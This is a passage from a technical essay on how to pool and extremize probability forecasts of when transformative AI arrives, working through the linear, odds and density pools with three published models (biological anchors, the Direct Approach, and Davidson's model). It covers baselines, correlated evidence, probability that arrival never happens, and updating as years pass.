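An even-odds baseline is hard to interpret for arrival dates. It gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030, by 2100 and by every other year, which puts half the probability on arrival before all of these years and half on no arrival at all, a belief nobody started from. Pushing the pooled forecast away from this baseline treats a low probability for an early year as evidence against arrival, when it may only reflect how little time there is.

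A more sensible baseline is itself an arrival-date distribution, with log-odds L₀(t) that rise over time. Extremizing then usually moves the median. In the year when the odds pool reaches 50%, L is 0 and the formula gives L* = −(d − 1)L₀. If the baseline probability of arrival by that year is below 50%, L₀ is negative and L* is positive, so the extremized forecast has already passed 50% and its median is earlier than the pool's. If the baseline probability is above 50%, the median moves later.

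Suppose the baseline gives 5% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. With the same factor of 1.415, the extremized forecast becomes 33% by 2030, 82% by 2050 and 94% by 2100. Straight-line interpolation puts the median in about 2037, six years earlier than it does for the odds pool. The probability for 2030 is more than twice the 12.8% obtained with even odds as the baseline, although the three forecasts and the factor are the same.

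Oddly, a sceptic who chooses a lower baseline gets a higher final probability, because forecasters who reached 20% from 1% must have seen stronger evidence than those who started at 5%. This reasoning is sound if the forecasters did start from the chosen baseline, but otherwise it assumes evidence they never had.

A baseline that changes over time can also produce an impossible forecast, in which the cumulative probability is lower for a later year than for an earlier one. The extremized log-odds are d × L(t) − (d − 1) × L₀(t), where d is the extremizing factor, L(t) is the pool's log-odds and L₀(t) is the baseline's. With a factor of 1.415, they fall wherever the baseline's log-odds rise more than about 3.4 times as fast as the pool's.

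### Where the factor comes from

The factor of 1.415 solves a worst-case problem. Someone chooses a rule for combining estimates, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows and how it relates to the truth, to make the rule do as badly as possible on average. Neyman and Roughgarden score the rule by squared error, on a scale where 0 means it does no better than the baseline and 1 means it does as well as someone who knew everything the experts know between them.

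For three experts, trusting one at random guarantees a score of at least 0.333, and averaging their forecasts guarantees 0.520. Pushing the average away from the baseline by a factor of 1.415 guarantees 0.596. No rule that ignores the baseline can guarantee more than 0.556, so knowing the baseline raises the score that can be guaranteed.

These guarantees hold only if the adversary is restricted. Suppose two experts each see one random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert alone can only report 50%, even though the two bits together determine the answer, so no formula can recover it from the two reports. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming diminishing returns, meaning roughly that what one expert knows is less useful to someone who already knows what the others know. The simplest version of this assumption is too weak to guarantee a better result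 than trusting a random expert, so they use a stricter one, under which any group of experts gets better at predicting another group's estimate when both groups learn what one more expert knows.

They also give a simpler example that shows why the factor is so far below 3. Three experts estimate the sum of three numbers drawn from the same bell curve, and each expert sees one of the numbers. If the numbers are independent, the right factor is 3. If they are always identical, each expert already knows the total and the right factor is 1. A factor of 1.5 guarantees a score of 0.75 whichever case holds, and no other factor does as well in both. The theorem's factor is lower because it has to cover many more possibilities. In both problems the factor hedges against not knowing how much the experts' information overlaps, so it is much less useful to someone who has a good idea of the overlap.

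### From estimates to log-odds

The theorem concerns estimates of a real-valued quantity, such as next year's economic growth. This includes probabilities, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. But the formula then applies to the average probability, not to the average log-odds. For 2100, the linear pool gives 86%, which is 36 points above an even-odds baseline, and multiplying that distance by 1.415 raises the forecast to 101%.

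*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) applies the same factor to log-odds instead, which keeps the pooled probability between 0 and 1. Sevilla says that this is his own extension and that it assumes log-odds forecasts also show diminishing returns. He tentatively recommends the method as a default, partly because it did well on resolved questions (covered in a later section).

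Sevilla reports that Neyman had reservations about a draft. Neyman doubted that the theorem's squared-error score is what matters most for probabilities, and thought the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true odds would be a better target. He was also unsure what the baseline log-odds mean in this setting, and thought the factor should ultimately come from data, with theory as a guide.

In a comment on the essay, Neyman added that a constant factor is probably not the best choice. He suspects that one should extremize less when the forecasts are closer together, because close agreement suggests that the experts know the same things. The three AI forecasts span 2.7 units of log-odds for 2030 but only 1.0 for 2100, so on this view the figure for 2100 should get a smaller push.

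### Extremizing a density

Extremizing the density pool means raising the pooled density to the power d and rescaling it. The result depends on whether time is measured in ordinary years or log years, because the weights on the forecasts now sum to d instead of 1. If f(x) is the pooled density x years from the start, extremizing in ordinary years gives a density proportional to f(x)^d. Extremizing in log years and converting back gives one proportional to x^(d−1) × f(x)^d, and the extra factor puts more probability on late dates.

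Suppose the pooled density is a bell curve in log years, with a median of 20 years and an 80% interval from about 6 to 72 years. Extremizing by 1.415 in log years narrows the curve and leaves the median at 20 years, but extremizing by the same factor in ordinary years moves the median to 14.9 years. The extremized odds pool does not depend on the choice of units, because the probability of arrival by a given date is the same in any units.

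Dividing time into periods has a similar effect. Extremizing the density pool's four periods lowers the probability of 2051–2100 from 20.9% to 18.5%. If every forecast spreads its probability for those fifty years evenly, splitting them into five decades doesn't change the density pool. But it lowers the extremized probability for the fifty years to 10.4%, because each decade has a small probability and the power shrinks small probabilities the most.

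The cause is a hidden baseline. Raising a density to a power without naming a baseline amounts to using a flat one, and a distribution that is flat per year is not flat per log year. Naming a baseline density f₀ removes the ambiguity:

f* = f₀^(1−d) × f^d / Z

The exponents 1 − d and d sum to 1, so the extra factors of x cancel when the units change. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defines its generalized logarithmic pool this way, treating each forecast as a change from a stated prior. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) likewise allows a separate base distribution in its version of the density pool. The difficulty is still deciding what people should have believed about arrival dates before they saw any of the models.

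### How much of the evidence is separate

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a small example to show that the forecasts alone cannot determine the right factor. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that comes up heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so choosing between the answers requires knowing what each forecaster saw.

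A result in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* makes it possible to say how the factor falls as overlap grows. It represents each forecaster's evidence as a number drawn from a bell curve, with one mean if the event will happen and the opposite mean if it will not. If the forecasters start at even odds, are equally well informed, and every pair has the same correlation ρ between their numbers once the outcome is fixed, the right factor for k forecasters is:

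d = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In a related model, Lichtendahl and colleagues derive the same expression for the total weight on equally good experts. The table shows the results of applying this expression to the odds pool of the three AI forecasts.

| Correlation | Factor | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.7% | 87.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 7.3% | 77.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.56 | 1.415 | 12.8% | 71.4% | 93.6% |
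| 0.8 | 1.15 | 17.3% | 67.8% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 20.5% | 65.6% | 86.9% |

Treating the three models as fully independent gives a 0.3% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never, but none of the models gives a probability close to that. The Neyman and Roughgarden factor corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between the models.

Nobody can measure the correlation from three forecasts of a single event, but it is probably high, because all three models project the available computation from hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI describes Davidson's approach as an explicit model of the economic processes that drive the trends the Direct Approach extrapolates. If progress in chips stalled, or companies reached their spending limit for a training run much sooner than expected, all three forecasts for 2100 would be too high. Their agreement on 78–91% is therefore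 partly the same evidence counted three times, but extremizing treats it as independent confirmation and raises the pooled figure from 86.9% to 93.6%.

The overlap is incomplete because the Direct Approach does not derive its compute requirement from the brain and uses different numbers for the shared trends. For example, Epoch AI starts from an estimate that computer vision algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a much faster rate than Cotra's. These differences are in the models' assumptions rather than in private observations. Two forecasters who flipped a coin separately can both be right about what they saw, but two modellers who assume different growth rates cannot both be right about the rate, so there is less reason to add up their conclusions.

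Satopää and colleagues offer the best argument for extremizing a little anyway. In their model, calibrated forecasters start at 50% and each see part of a common pool of information. If they see different amounts, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it, however much their information overlaps. (The forecasts are averaged on the scale of standard deviations of a bell curve, which behaves much like log-odds.) Satopää and colleagues also expect the right push to grow with the number and diversity of the forecasters, and to shrink with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the problem. All of these considerations favor a small push for three models with common ancestry answering a very hard question, so a factor somewhat above 1 is defensible, but 1.4 looks too high.

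### When to move towards the baseline

Sometimes the average is already too extreme. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Before seeing any data, both consider every default rate equally likely, which puts the chance at 50%. Each expert then sees the records of two past borrowers. The first sees two defaults and reports 75%, while the second sees one default and one repayment and reports 50%.

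If the experts saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 66.7%, which is further from 50% than the average of 62.5%. Suppose instead that one borrower appears in both samples. That borrower must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. There were then three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the right answer is 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice and the repayment once.

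The same overlap can also call for a push away from the baseline. If both experts had reported 75%, all three borrowers would have defaulted and the right answer would be 80%. Shared information alone is not a reason to move towards the baseline, because the right direction depends on whether the shared evidence pulled the average away from it.

That is probably what happened with the 2030 figure. Biological anchors and Davidson give 8% and 13%, and both assume the same slow growth rate for effective compute, so the odds pool counts that assumption twice. To count the two models as one forecast, we can average their log-odds and then average the result with the Direct Approach. This gives 28.0% by 2030 instead of 20.5%. The correction moves the probability towards 50%, while extremizing the original pool by 1.415 lowers it to 12.8%. Effective compute actually grew much faster than the two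 models assumed, so extremizing would have added confidence to a mistake they shared.

The same correction raises the pooled probability for 2050 from 65.6% to 71.5%, which happens to match the extremized figure, and the probability for 2100 from 86.9% to 88.0%. No single factor reproduces this pattern, because the correction changes the weights. When two forecasts overlap and a third is more distinct, reducing the weight of the overlapping pair directly addresses the double counting.

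Overconfidence is a separate reason to move towards the baseline. The formula for correlated evidence never gives a factor below 1, but it assumes calibrated forecasters. If forecasters overstate the strength of their evidence, the pooled log-odds are too far from the baseline and the right factor can be less than 1. With an even-odds baseline, a factor of 0.8 would give 25.3% by 2030, 62.6% by 2050 and 81.9% by 2100. This would widen the distribution on both sides without changing the median.

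## When a forecast says the technology may never arrive

Extremizing the odds pool cuts the probability left over after 2100 from 13.1% to 6.4%. Whether that cut is reasonable depends on what the leftover probability represents. If a forecaster's cumulative probability stops at 78%, the other 22% may be the chance that the technology never arrives, and only in that case is it strictly "never mass". The forecast may instead end in 2100 and leave out later arrivals. The forecaster may also have reserved some probability for a case that none of the model's hypotheses covers. Or the curve may count simulated runs, some of which had not reached the target when the simulation stopped.

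### What the three models leave over

| Model | Left over in 2100 | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 22% | 10 points for requirements above every anchor, 12 for requirements still unaffordable in 2100 |
| Direct Approach | 9% | Runs in which effective compute stays below the requirement until 2100 |
| Davidson | 11% | Runs without full automation by 2100 |

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reserved 10% of the probability for requirements above even the evolution anchor, but nothing in the framework indicates how far above. Cotra drew an arbitrary "dummy distribution" on the chart for this 10% but left it out of the calculation of dates. The calculation instead assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century in this case, which Cotra calls somewhat conservative. The reserve therefore supplies 10 of the 22 percentage points assigned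 to no arrival this century. The other 12 come from the anchors, mainly the evolution and long-horizon anchors, which have the largest requirements.

The size of the reserve is a judgement. One of Cotra's reasons for keeping it small is that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than nervous systems performed in one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. Cotra thought a reserve of 25% would also be defensible, but saw no good case for 50% or more. Raising the reserve to 25% and shrinking the anchors in proportion would lower the probability of arrival by 2100 from 78% to 65% and move the median from 2052 to the late 2060s.

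The Direct Approach does not reserve any probability for the technology never arriving. Most of the 9% of its runs that fall short by 2100 would probably meet the requirement eventually. Because Epoch AI caps algorithmic gains and limits spending to a share of world output, effective compute grows only as fast as the world economy once hardware also stops improving. At the simulation's central rate of about 2.6% a year, a tenfold increase takes 90 years, so a run that had a tenth of the compute it needed in 2100 would meet the requirement around 2190. In about one run in twenty, the world economy shrinks, and some of those runs may never meet it.

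Davidson's 11% is also the share of runs that did not finish. The published results include a mean date of 2051.5 for full automation, but a run with no date cannot contribute to a mean. A rough reconstruction from the published quantiles gives a mean of about 2052 if the unfinished runs count as arrivals in 2100, and about 2046 if they are excluded. The published mean therefore probably uses 2100 as their arrival date. The median avoids this problem because calculating it requires knowing only that those runs finish late.

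None of the three models estimates the chance that transformative AI never arrives. Epoch AI notes that biological anchors ignores outside events that could hamper development, so its 22% chance of no arrival by 2100 includes nothing for a permanent ban or a war that ends AI research. Of that 22%, 12 points depend on how fast the inputs grow. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's compute requirements but replaced the projections for hardware prices, spending and algorithms with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster's inputs raised the chance of no arrival by 2100 from 22% to about 40%, and the most conservative inputs raised it to 69%. Effective compute has grown faster than Cotra assumed, which is a reason to shrink the 12 points but doesn't directly affect the reserve.

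### Rescaling to 100%

Forecasters can remove leftover probability by rescaling the distribution, as Epoch AI did with the Direct Approach until January 2024. The rescaling seems to have affected the graphs but not the model's numerical output. In a companion analysis, Hadshar ran the 2023 version with its default inputs and recorded a probability of 80% by 2100, whereas someone reading the graph would have got 100%.

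Rescaling divides every cumulative probability by the probability of arrival by 2100. If that is 80%, the rescaled curve reaches 50% when the original reaches only 40%, so the median moves earlier. How much earlier depends on how much probability was missing:

| Forecast | By 2100 | Median | Median after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach (current version) | 91% | 2029 | About half a year earlier |
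| Davidson | 89% | 2043 | 2041 |
| Biological anchors | 78% | 2052 | 2046 |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' inputs | 60% | About 2090 | About 2063 |
| Biological anchors, most conservative inputs | 31% | After 2100 | About 2068 |

The rescaled medians come from straight-line interpolation between published points. In the bottom row, arrival this century is unlikely under the original forecast, yet the rescaled median falls well within the century. That median correctly describes when the technology arrives if it arrives by 2100, but it is a mistake to pool it with forecasts that don't assume arrival by then.

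The 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel assumes that AGI comes at all. If a single forecaster held that date and the panel's 80% chance of arrival before 2100, their overall median would be later than 2050, because the probability of arrival assuming AGI comes has to reach 62.5% before the overall probability reaches 50%.

Fitting a smooth curve also removes the probability assigned to "never", but does so by moving it to later dates. Epoch AI's 2023 review fitted gamma distributions, whose cumulative probability always rises to 100% eventually. Holden Karnofsky had forecast a probability of roughly two thirds by 2100, and the fitted curve reached 90% in 2241. For the pool of model-based forecasts, it reached 90% in 3022. Karnofsky gave no 90% date himself, so the 2241 figure comes from the choice of curve. Epoch AI warned that the extrapolation is partly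 subjective and would misrepresent some of the forecasters' beliefs.

### Never mass in the linear pool and the odds pool

In a linear pool, the probability that the technology never arrives is the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual forecasts give to that outcome. If a sceptic gives 80% and an optimist gives 0%, equal weights produce 40%. The pooled 14% for "later or never" in the three AI forecasts is the same kind of average, and Cotra's reserve contributes 3.3 percentage points of it.

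The odds pool's veto also applies to the probability that the technology never arrives. The sceptic puts the odds of that at 4 to 1 and the optimist puts them at 0, so the pooled odds are 0 and the pooled forecast treats eventual arrival as certain.

The pool approaches this limit slowly. Suppose the sceptic's curve has already levelled off at 20%, and let s be the probability that the optimist still gives to no arrival so far. The pooled odds of no arrival are:

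√(4 × s/(1 − s))

| Optimist's remaining probability | Linear pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 1% | 40.5% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 40.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.01% | 40.0% | 2.0% |

If the optimist's remaining probability halves every ten years, it takes 66 years to fall to 1% and 133 years to fall to 0.01%. The wait can be far longer with a fatter tail. If the optimist's forecast is log-logistic with a median of 40 years and a steepness of 1, the pooled probability of no arrival takes about 13,000 years to fall below 10%. The odds pool's probability of arrival approaches 1 in the limit, but it stays noticeably below 1 over any period that matters for planning.

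An analyst who doesn't think arrival is certain can still give a forecast a never mass of zero by fitting a gamma, log-logistic or bell curve to a few published points, because all three curves rise to 100%. As with any zero in the odds pool, the result then depends on what replaces it. Suppose someone reads Cotra's 10% reserve as a true never mass and has to supply figures for the other two models. At 1% each, the odds pool gives 2.2% and the linear pool 4.0%. At 0.01% each, the odds pool gives 0.1% and the linear pool 3.3%. Nobody has estimated those probabilities well enough to choose between 1% and 0.01%, so the linear pool is the safer rule for the never mass.

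### Disagreement about dates inflates never in the density pool

The density pool has a stranger defect. Even when two forecasts give the same chance that the technology never arrives, the pool can give a much higher one because the forecasts disagree about when it would arrive.

Suppose both forecasts give probability n to never. Let g₁(t) and g₂(t) be their densities for the arrival date, given that the technology does arrive. The full density in each forecast is then (1 − n)g₁(t) or (1 − n)g₂(t), plus a lump of probability n on never. With equal weights, the geometric means before rescaling are:

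Never: √(n × n) = n

Arrival at any date: ∫ √((1 − n)g₁(t) × (1 − n)g₂(t)) dt = (1 − n)B

Here B = ∫ √(g₁(t)g₂(t)) dt, which statisticians call the Bhattacharyya coefficient. It measures how much the two date forecasts overlap, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they have no dates in common. The two terms add up to n + (1 − n)B, so rescaling gives:

Pooled never mass = n / (n + (1 − n)B)

If n is 10%, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9B). For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres d years apart, B is exp(−d²/(8σ²)). The table uses σ = 5 years, as in the earlier pair of forecasts centred on 2035 and 2055.

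| Years between the centres | Overlap B | Pooled never mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 11.8 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.135 | 45% |
| 21.5 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 30 | 0.011 | 91% |

If two forecasters are each 90% sure that the technology will arrive, but one expects it around 2035 and the other around 2065, logarithmic pooling would give a 91% chance that it never does. The method multiplies their forecasts, which gives every date a low pooled density because at least one forecaster considers it unlikely. "Never" is the only outcome to which both give as much as 10%, so it remains relatively likely after the multiplication, and rescaling then raises its probability.

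The derivation extends to any number of forecasts, with any weights and any probabilities of never. B becomes the area under the weighted geometric mean of the date densities, and the density pool's odds of never equal the odds pool's odds of never divided by B. If "never" includes arrival after 2100 and the earlier years are divided into the usual three periods, B is 0.85 for the three AI forecasts. The probability of never is then 13.1% under the odds pool and 15.1% under the density pool. Merging the three periods into one raises B to 1, so the two pools agree.

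This behaviour would make sense if each forecaster had reliable evidence against the other's dates, but it makes much less sense for rival models. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* contains a related dispute. David Roodman proposed combining Cotra's anchors under a restriction that the frameworks agree, which commenters took to mean multiplying their distributions. One commenter, who allowed that they might be missing something, objected that multiplication suits separate sources of information about the requirement, whereas the anchors are competing hypotheses. Biological anchors and the Direct Approach compete in the same way, so their disagreement about dates is hardly a reason to think the technology will never come.

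### Extremizing, and medians that do not exist

Extremizing the odds pool from an even-odds baseline lowers the probability that the technology never arrives if it is below 50% and raises it if it is above 50%. With the factor of 1.415, a pooled probability of 20% becomes 12.3%, 60% becomes 64.0%, and zero stays at zero.

With a different baseline, extremizing can instead raise the probability of "never". If forecasters initially gave "never" a 10% chance and their pooled forecast is now 20%, they have presumably seen evidence against arrival, and extremizing raises the figure to 25.9%. This requires a baseline probability that transformative AI is never built, which is even harder to justify than a baseline for its arrival date.

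Omitting "never" from the baseline causes a worse problem. The extremized log-odds are d × L(t) − (d − 1) × L₀(t), where L and L₀ are the log-odds of the pool and the baseline. If the baseline rises towards 100% while the pool levels off at 87%, L₀ grows without limit but L does not. The extremized probability that the technology has arrived then eventually falls towards zero, which is impossible because the probability of arrival by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. The baseline must therefore give some probability to "never" whenever the pool does.

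Never mass also determines whether the pool has a median. A linear pool has no median if the forecasts' average never mass is above 50%, and an odds pool has none if their average log-odds of never are above zero. For two equally weighted forecasts, these conditions are equivalent. The sceptic at 80% and the optimist at 0% still have a pooled median. If the sceptic's curve has levelled off at 20% by then, their pooled median is the date when the optimist's cumulative probability reaches 80%, well into the optimist's tail, where forecasts are usually least reliable. With more forecasts, only one of the pools may have a median. For example, never masses of 95%, 30% and 20% average 48%, so the linear pool has a median, but the odds pool has a never mass of 56% and therefore no median.

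The density pool can have no median even when every forecast has one. In the example where each forecast gives a 10% chance that the technology never arrives and has a standard deviation of five years, this happens once the forecasts' centres are more than 21 years apart. Extremizing from even odds neither creates nor removes a median.

A small change in weights can move a published pool's median past 2100. Pooling the five model-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review gives a 54% probability of arrival by 2100 and a median of 2089. Another of Davidson's models, based on how long AI research has gone on without success, gives 20% by 2100. Moving a tenth of the total weight to it from biological anchors would lower the pooled probability to about 48%. The median would then fall after 2100, on a date that depends largely on the fitted curves.

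A missing median causes difficulty when averaging medians. Hadshar reports averages of five repetitions of the Direct Approach simulation, because each repetition gives slightly different results. In about 50 repetitions, three returned a median of "after 2100", many decades later than the rest. After consulting Epoch AI, the analysts judged these to be a software glitch and dropped them. That was probably right, but a forecast can also produce this result correctly if it gives a high probability that the technology never arrives, and dropping it would bias the average towards early dates. Averaging the curves before taking a median avoids the problem.

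### Pooling in two stages

The direct remedy for the density pool is to keep "whether" apart from "when". Each forecast supplies a probability aᵢ that the technology ever arrives and a distribution Gᵢ(t) for the date if it does, where Gᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t)/aᵢ. One rule pools the aᵢ into a, another (or the same one) pools the Gᵢ into G, and the final forecast is:

F(t) = a × G(t)

Two forecasts that each give never 10% now pool to 10%, however far apart their dates are. For the three AI models, the probability of arrival by 2100 has to stand in for the probability of ever arriving, since none of them publishes the latter. With equal weights the results are:

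| | By 2030 | By 2050 | Later than 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 26.0% | 63.3% | 14.0% |
| Linear pool in two stages | 25.1% | 62.7% | 14.0% |
| Odds pool | 20.5% | 65.6% | 13.1% |
| Odds pool in two stages | 21.1% | 67.2% | 13.1% |
| Density pool | 21.1% | 63.9% | 15.1% |
| Density pool in two stages | 21.6% | 65.4% | 13.1% |

The two-stage version of the density pool here uses the odds pool for the probability of arrival by 2100. All the changes are small because the three models give fairly similar probabilities of arrival by 2100 and their date distributions overlap a good deal.

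Pooling forecasts of whether the technology arrives separately from forecasts of when it arrives does not stop a single forecast from reducing the pooled probability of "never" to zero. If the sceptic gives "never" a probability of 80% and the optimist gives it 0%, pooling their odds still gives 0%. A linear pool gives 40%, and the analyst can still use a logarithmic pool for the dates.

Pooling in two stages also gives a sceptic's forecast more weight on dates than it warrants. Suppose one forecast gives a 90% chance that the technology ever arrives and, if it does, an 80% chance that it comes by 2050, or 72% overall. Another gives a 10% chance that it ever arrives, and then only after 2050. With equal weights, the ordinary linear pool gives 36% by 2050. Pooling in two stages gives 50% for ever arriving and 40% for arrival by 2050 if it does, or 20% overall. On the lottery reading of the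 linear pool, 36% is right. If the technology arrives, the first forecast is nine times as likely as the second to be the one to believe, so it should have nine times the weight on dates. Weighting the dates this way gives 36% again, and in general makes two-stage pooling identical to the ordinary linear pool.

Pooling in two stages weakens the density pool's guarantee on the logarithmic score. Its advantage over the models' average penalty rises from 0.155 to 0.179 if the technology arrives by 2100, but falls to 0.012 if it does not. In return, disagreement about dates cannot inflate the pooled probability of "never".

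When models stop at a fixed year, the analyst has to choose a cutoff year to separate the question of whether the technology arrives from the question of when. Moving the cutoff from 2100 to 2050 raises the two-stage odds pool's figure for 2030 from 21.1% to 21.7%. The difference is negligible here but would be larger for forecasts that disagree more about the far future. Asking every forecaster directly for the chance that the technology never arrives would remove the need to choose a cutoff.

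## Updating the pool as years pass without arrival

A forecast published in 2020 gives some probability to years that have since passed. Anyone who uses it later has to condition on no arrival so far, which means dropping the probability of the past years and dividing the rest by the probability the forecast gave to no arrival in those years. Someone pooling several forecasts can condition each one before pooling or condition the pooled forecast, and the order often changes the result.

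Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Biological anchors gave 39% to arrival in 2031–2050 and 92% to arrival after 2030 or never, so its probability of arrival by 2050 becomes 39/92, or 42.4%. The same division gives 28/43, or 65.1%, for the Direct Approach and 45/87, or 51.7%, for Davidson. With equal weights, the three rules give these probabilities of arrival by 2050:

| | Condition, then pool | Pool, then condition |
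|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| Odds pool | 53.2% | 56.7% |
| Density pool (four periods) | 54.2% | 54.2% |

Waiting also brings the forecasts closer together. By straight-line interpolation, the medians move from 2052, 2029 and 2043 to about 2059, 2045 and 2049, so the widest gap shrinks from 23 years to 14.

### The linear pool: survival changes the weights

If we condition each forecast first and keep equal weights, we get the average of 42.4%, 65.1% and 51.7%, which is 53.1%. To pool first, we add the three forecasts' probabilities for 2031–2050, which total 112 percentage points, and divide by their total for everything after 2030, which is 222 points. This gives 50.5%.

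The difference comes from the weights. Let Sᵢ(s) be the probability that forecast i gave to no arrival by year s. Conditioning the linear pool gives:

F(t | no arrival by s) = Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ(t) − Fᵢ(s)) / Σ wᵢSᵢ(s) = Σ vᵢ × (Fᵢ(t) − Fᵢ(s)) / Sᵢ(s)

where vᵢ = wᵢSᵢ(s) / Σ wⱼSⱼ(s)

This is again a linear pool of the conditioned forecasts, but with new weights vᵢ. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight times the forecast's probability of what happened, which is Bayes' rule applied to which model to believe. Biological anchors now has a weight of 92/222, or 41%, the Direct Approach 19% and Davidson 39%. The Direct Approach loses weight because its probability of no arrival by the end of 2030 was only 43%. Conditioning each forecast and then averaging them with the old weights ignores this evidence about the models.

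Pooling first gives a lower figure for 2050 because it reduces the weight on the Direct Approach, whose forecast is still the earliest of the three. For arrival by 2100, given no arrival by 2030, pooling first gives a higher figure, 81.1% rather than 80.8%, because the Direct Approach's probability is 79%, slightly below the average of the three.

Keeping the old weights also leads to inconsistent bets. Suppose someone who follows the linear pool today sells a ticket that pays $1 if the technology arrives between 2030 and 2050 and refunds the price if it arrives by 2030. Their fair price is 50.5 cents. If 2030 passes without arrival and they average again with equal weights, they will pay 53.1 cents for the same ticket. A bookmaker who buys now and sells back then makes 2.6 cents. By adding a small side bet on arrival by 2030, at the pool's own odds of 26%, the bookmaker can make 1.9 cents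 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Stewart and Ojea Quintana report in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that Russell and colleagues raised this objection to every rule for which the order of pooling and updating matters. Revising the weights removes the inconsistency here, because both prices are then 50.5 cents.

### The odds pool: condition first

For the odds pool, conditioning first means averaging the log-odds of 42.4%, 65.1% and 51.7%, which gives 53.2%. Pooling first uses the earlier pooled figures of 20.5% by 2030 and 65.6% by 2050. Dividing the 45.1-point difference by the remaining 79.5 points gives 56.7%.

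Pooling first never gives the lower answer under this rule. To see why, divide each forecast into three parts: aᵢ for arrival by 2030, bᵢ for 2031–2050 and cᵢ for later or never. Let G stand for the weighted geometric mean across the forecasts. This mean is superadditive:

G(a + b) ≥ G(a) + G(b)

Dividing both sides by G(a + b) turns the right-hand side into the geometric mean of the shares aᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ) plus the geometric mean of the shares bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ). Each geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean of the same shares, and the two arithmetic means add to 1.

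The two orders give these odds of arrival by 2050:

Condition first: G(b) / G(c)

Pool first: [G(a + b)G(b + c) − G(a)G(c)] / [G(c)(G(a) + G(b + c))]

If G(a + b) equaled G(a) + G(b) and G(b + c) equaled G(b) + G(c), the lower expression would simplify to G(b)/G(c) and the order would not matter. But the expression increases with both G(a + b) and G(b + c), so superadditivity can only raise it. In percentage points, G(a) is 18.1 and G(b) is 36.6, which add up to 54.7, while G(a + b) is 61.4. The gap is large because the forecasts disagree so much about how to divide the probability of arrival by 2050 between early and late years.

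The extra probability can appear even when the forecasts agree about the future. Suppose one forecast gives 8% by 2030 and 54% by 2050, and another gives 57% and 78.5%. If 2030 passes without arrival, each gives exactly 50% for arrival by 2050. Pooling these conditional forecasts gives 50%, but pooling the original forecasts and then conditioning gives 56.4%. No evidence supports the extra 6.4 points, so anyone using the odds pool should condition each forecast before pooling.

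### The density pool: the order makes no difference

Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if it gives the same distribution whether experts combine their opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment. They credit the term to Madansky (1964). According to RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the idea is that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian.

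The density pool has this property. Let L(t) be the likelihood of the evidence, meaning how probable the evidence is if the technology arrives at date t. Updating forecast i multiplies its density by L(t) and rescales. Leaving out the constants, which the final rescaling removes, pooling the updated forecasts gives:

(L f₁)^w₁ × … × (L fₙ)^wₙ = L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × f₁^w₁ × … × fₙ^wₙ

The weights sum to 1, so this is L times the original product, which is what updating the pool gives.

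If there is no arrival by 2030, L is 0 for dates up to 2030 and 1 for later dates. The geometric means for the three remaining periods are 36.6%, 17.9% and 13.0%, and the first is 54.2% of their sum. Conditioning each forecast before pooling divides all three means by the same number, about 0.70, so their proportions do not change.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the density pool, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, is the only rule with this property. Dietrich and List explain that the property alone also permits a generalized density pool whose weights depend on the forecasts, and that the extra assumptions that exclude it are technical and not especially compelling. The linear pool has the property only if one forecast has all the weight, according to Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012),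 in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*.

For a yes-or-no question, the odds pool is the same as the density pool, but it passes this test only if, for each answer, every forecast gives the evidence the same likelihood. These forecasts do not meet that condition. If the technology arrives by 2050, the chance that it has not arrived by 2030 is 83% under biological anchors, 33% under the Direct Approach and 78% under Davidson. Years without arrival therefore count against arrival by 2050 more strongly under some forecasts than others. The density pool avoids this problem because it treats each period separately, and the evidence either rules a period out or leaves it possible, regardless of the forecast.

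Extremizing the density pool from a flat baseline makes the weights sum to more than 1, so the likelihood enters as L^d, where d is the extremizing factor. Updating on survival still gives the same result before or after pooling, because its likelihoods are 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power. For other evidence, the order matters. With a factor of 1.415, a discovery that triples the odds of one period against another in every forecast would multiply the pooled odds by 4.7 if the forecasters updated on it before pooling, but only by 3 if the analyst applied it afterwards.

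### Should evidence change the weights?

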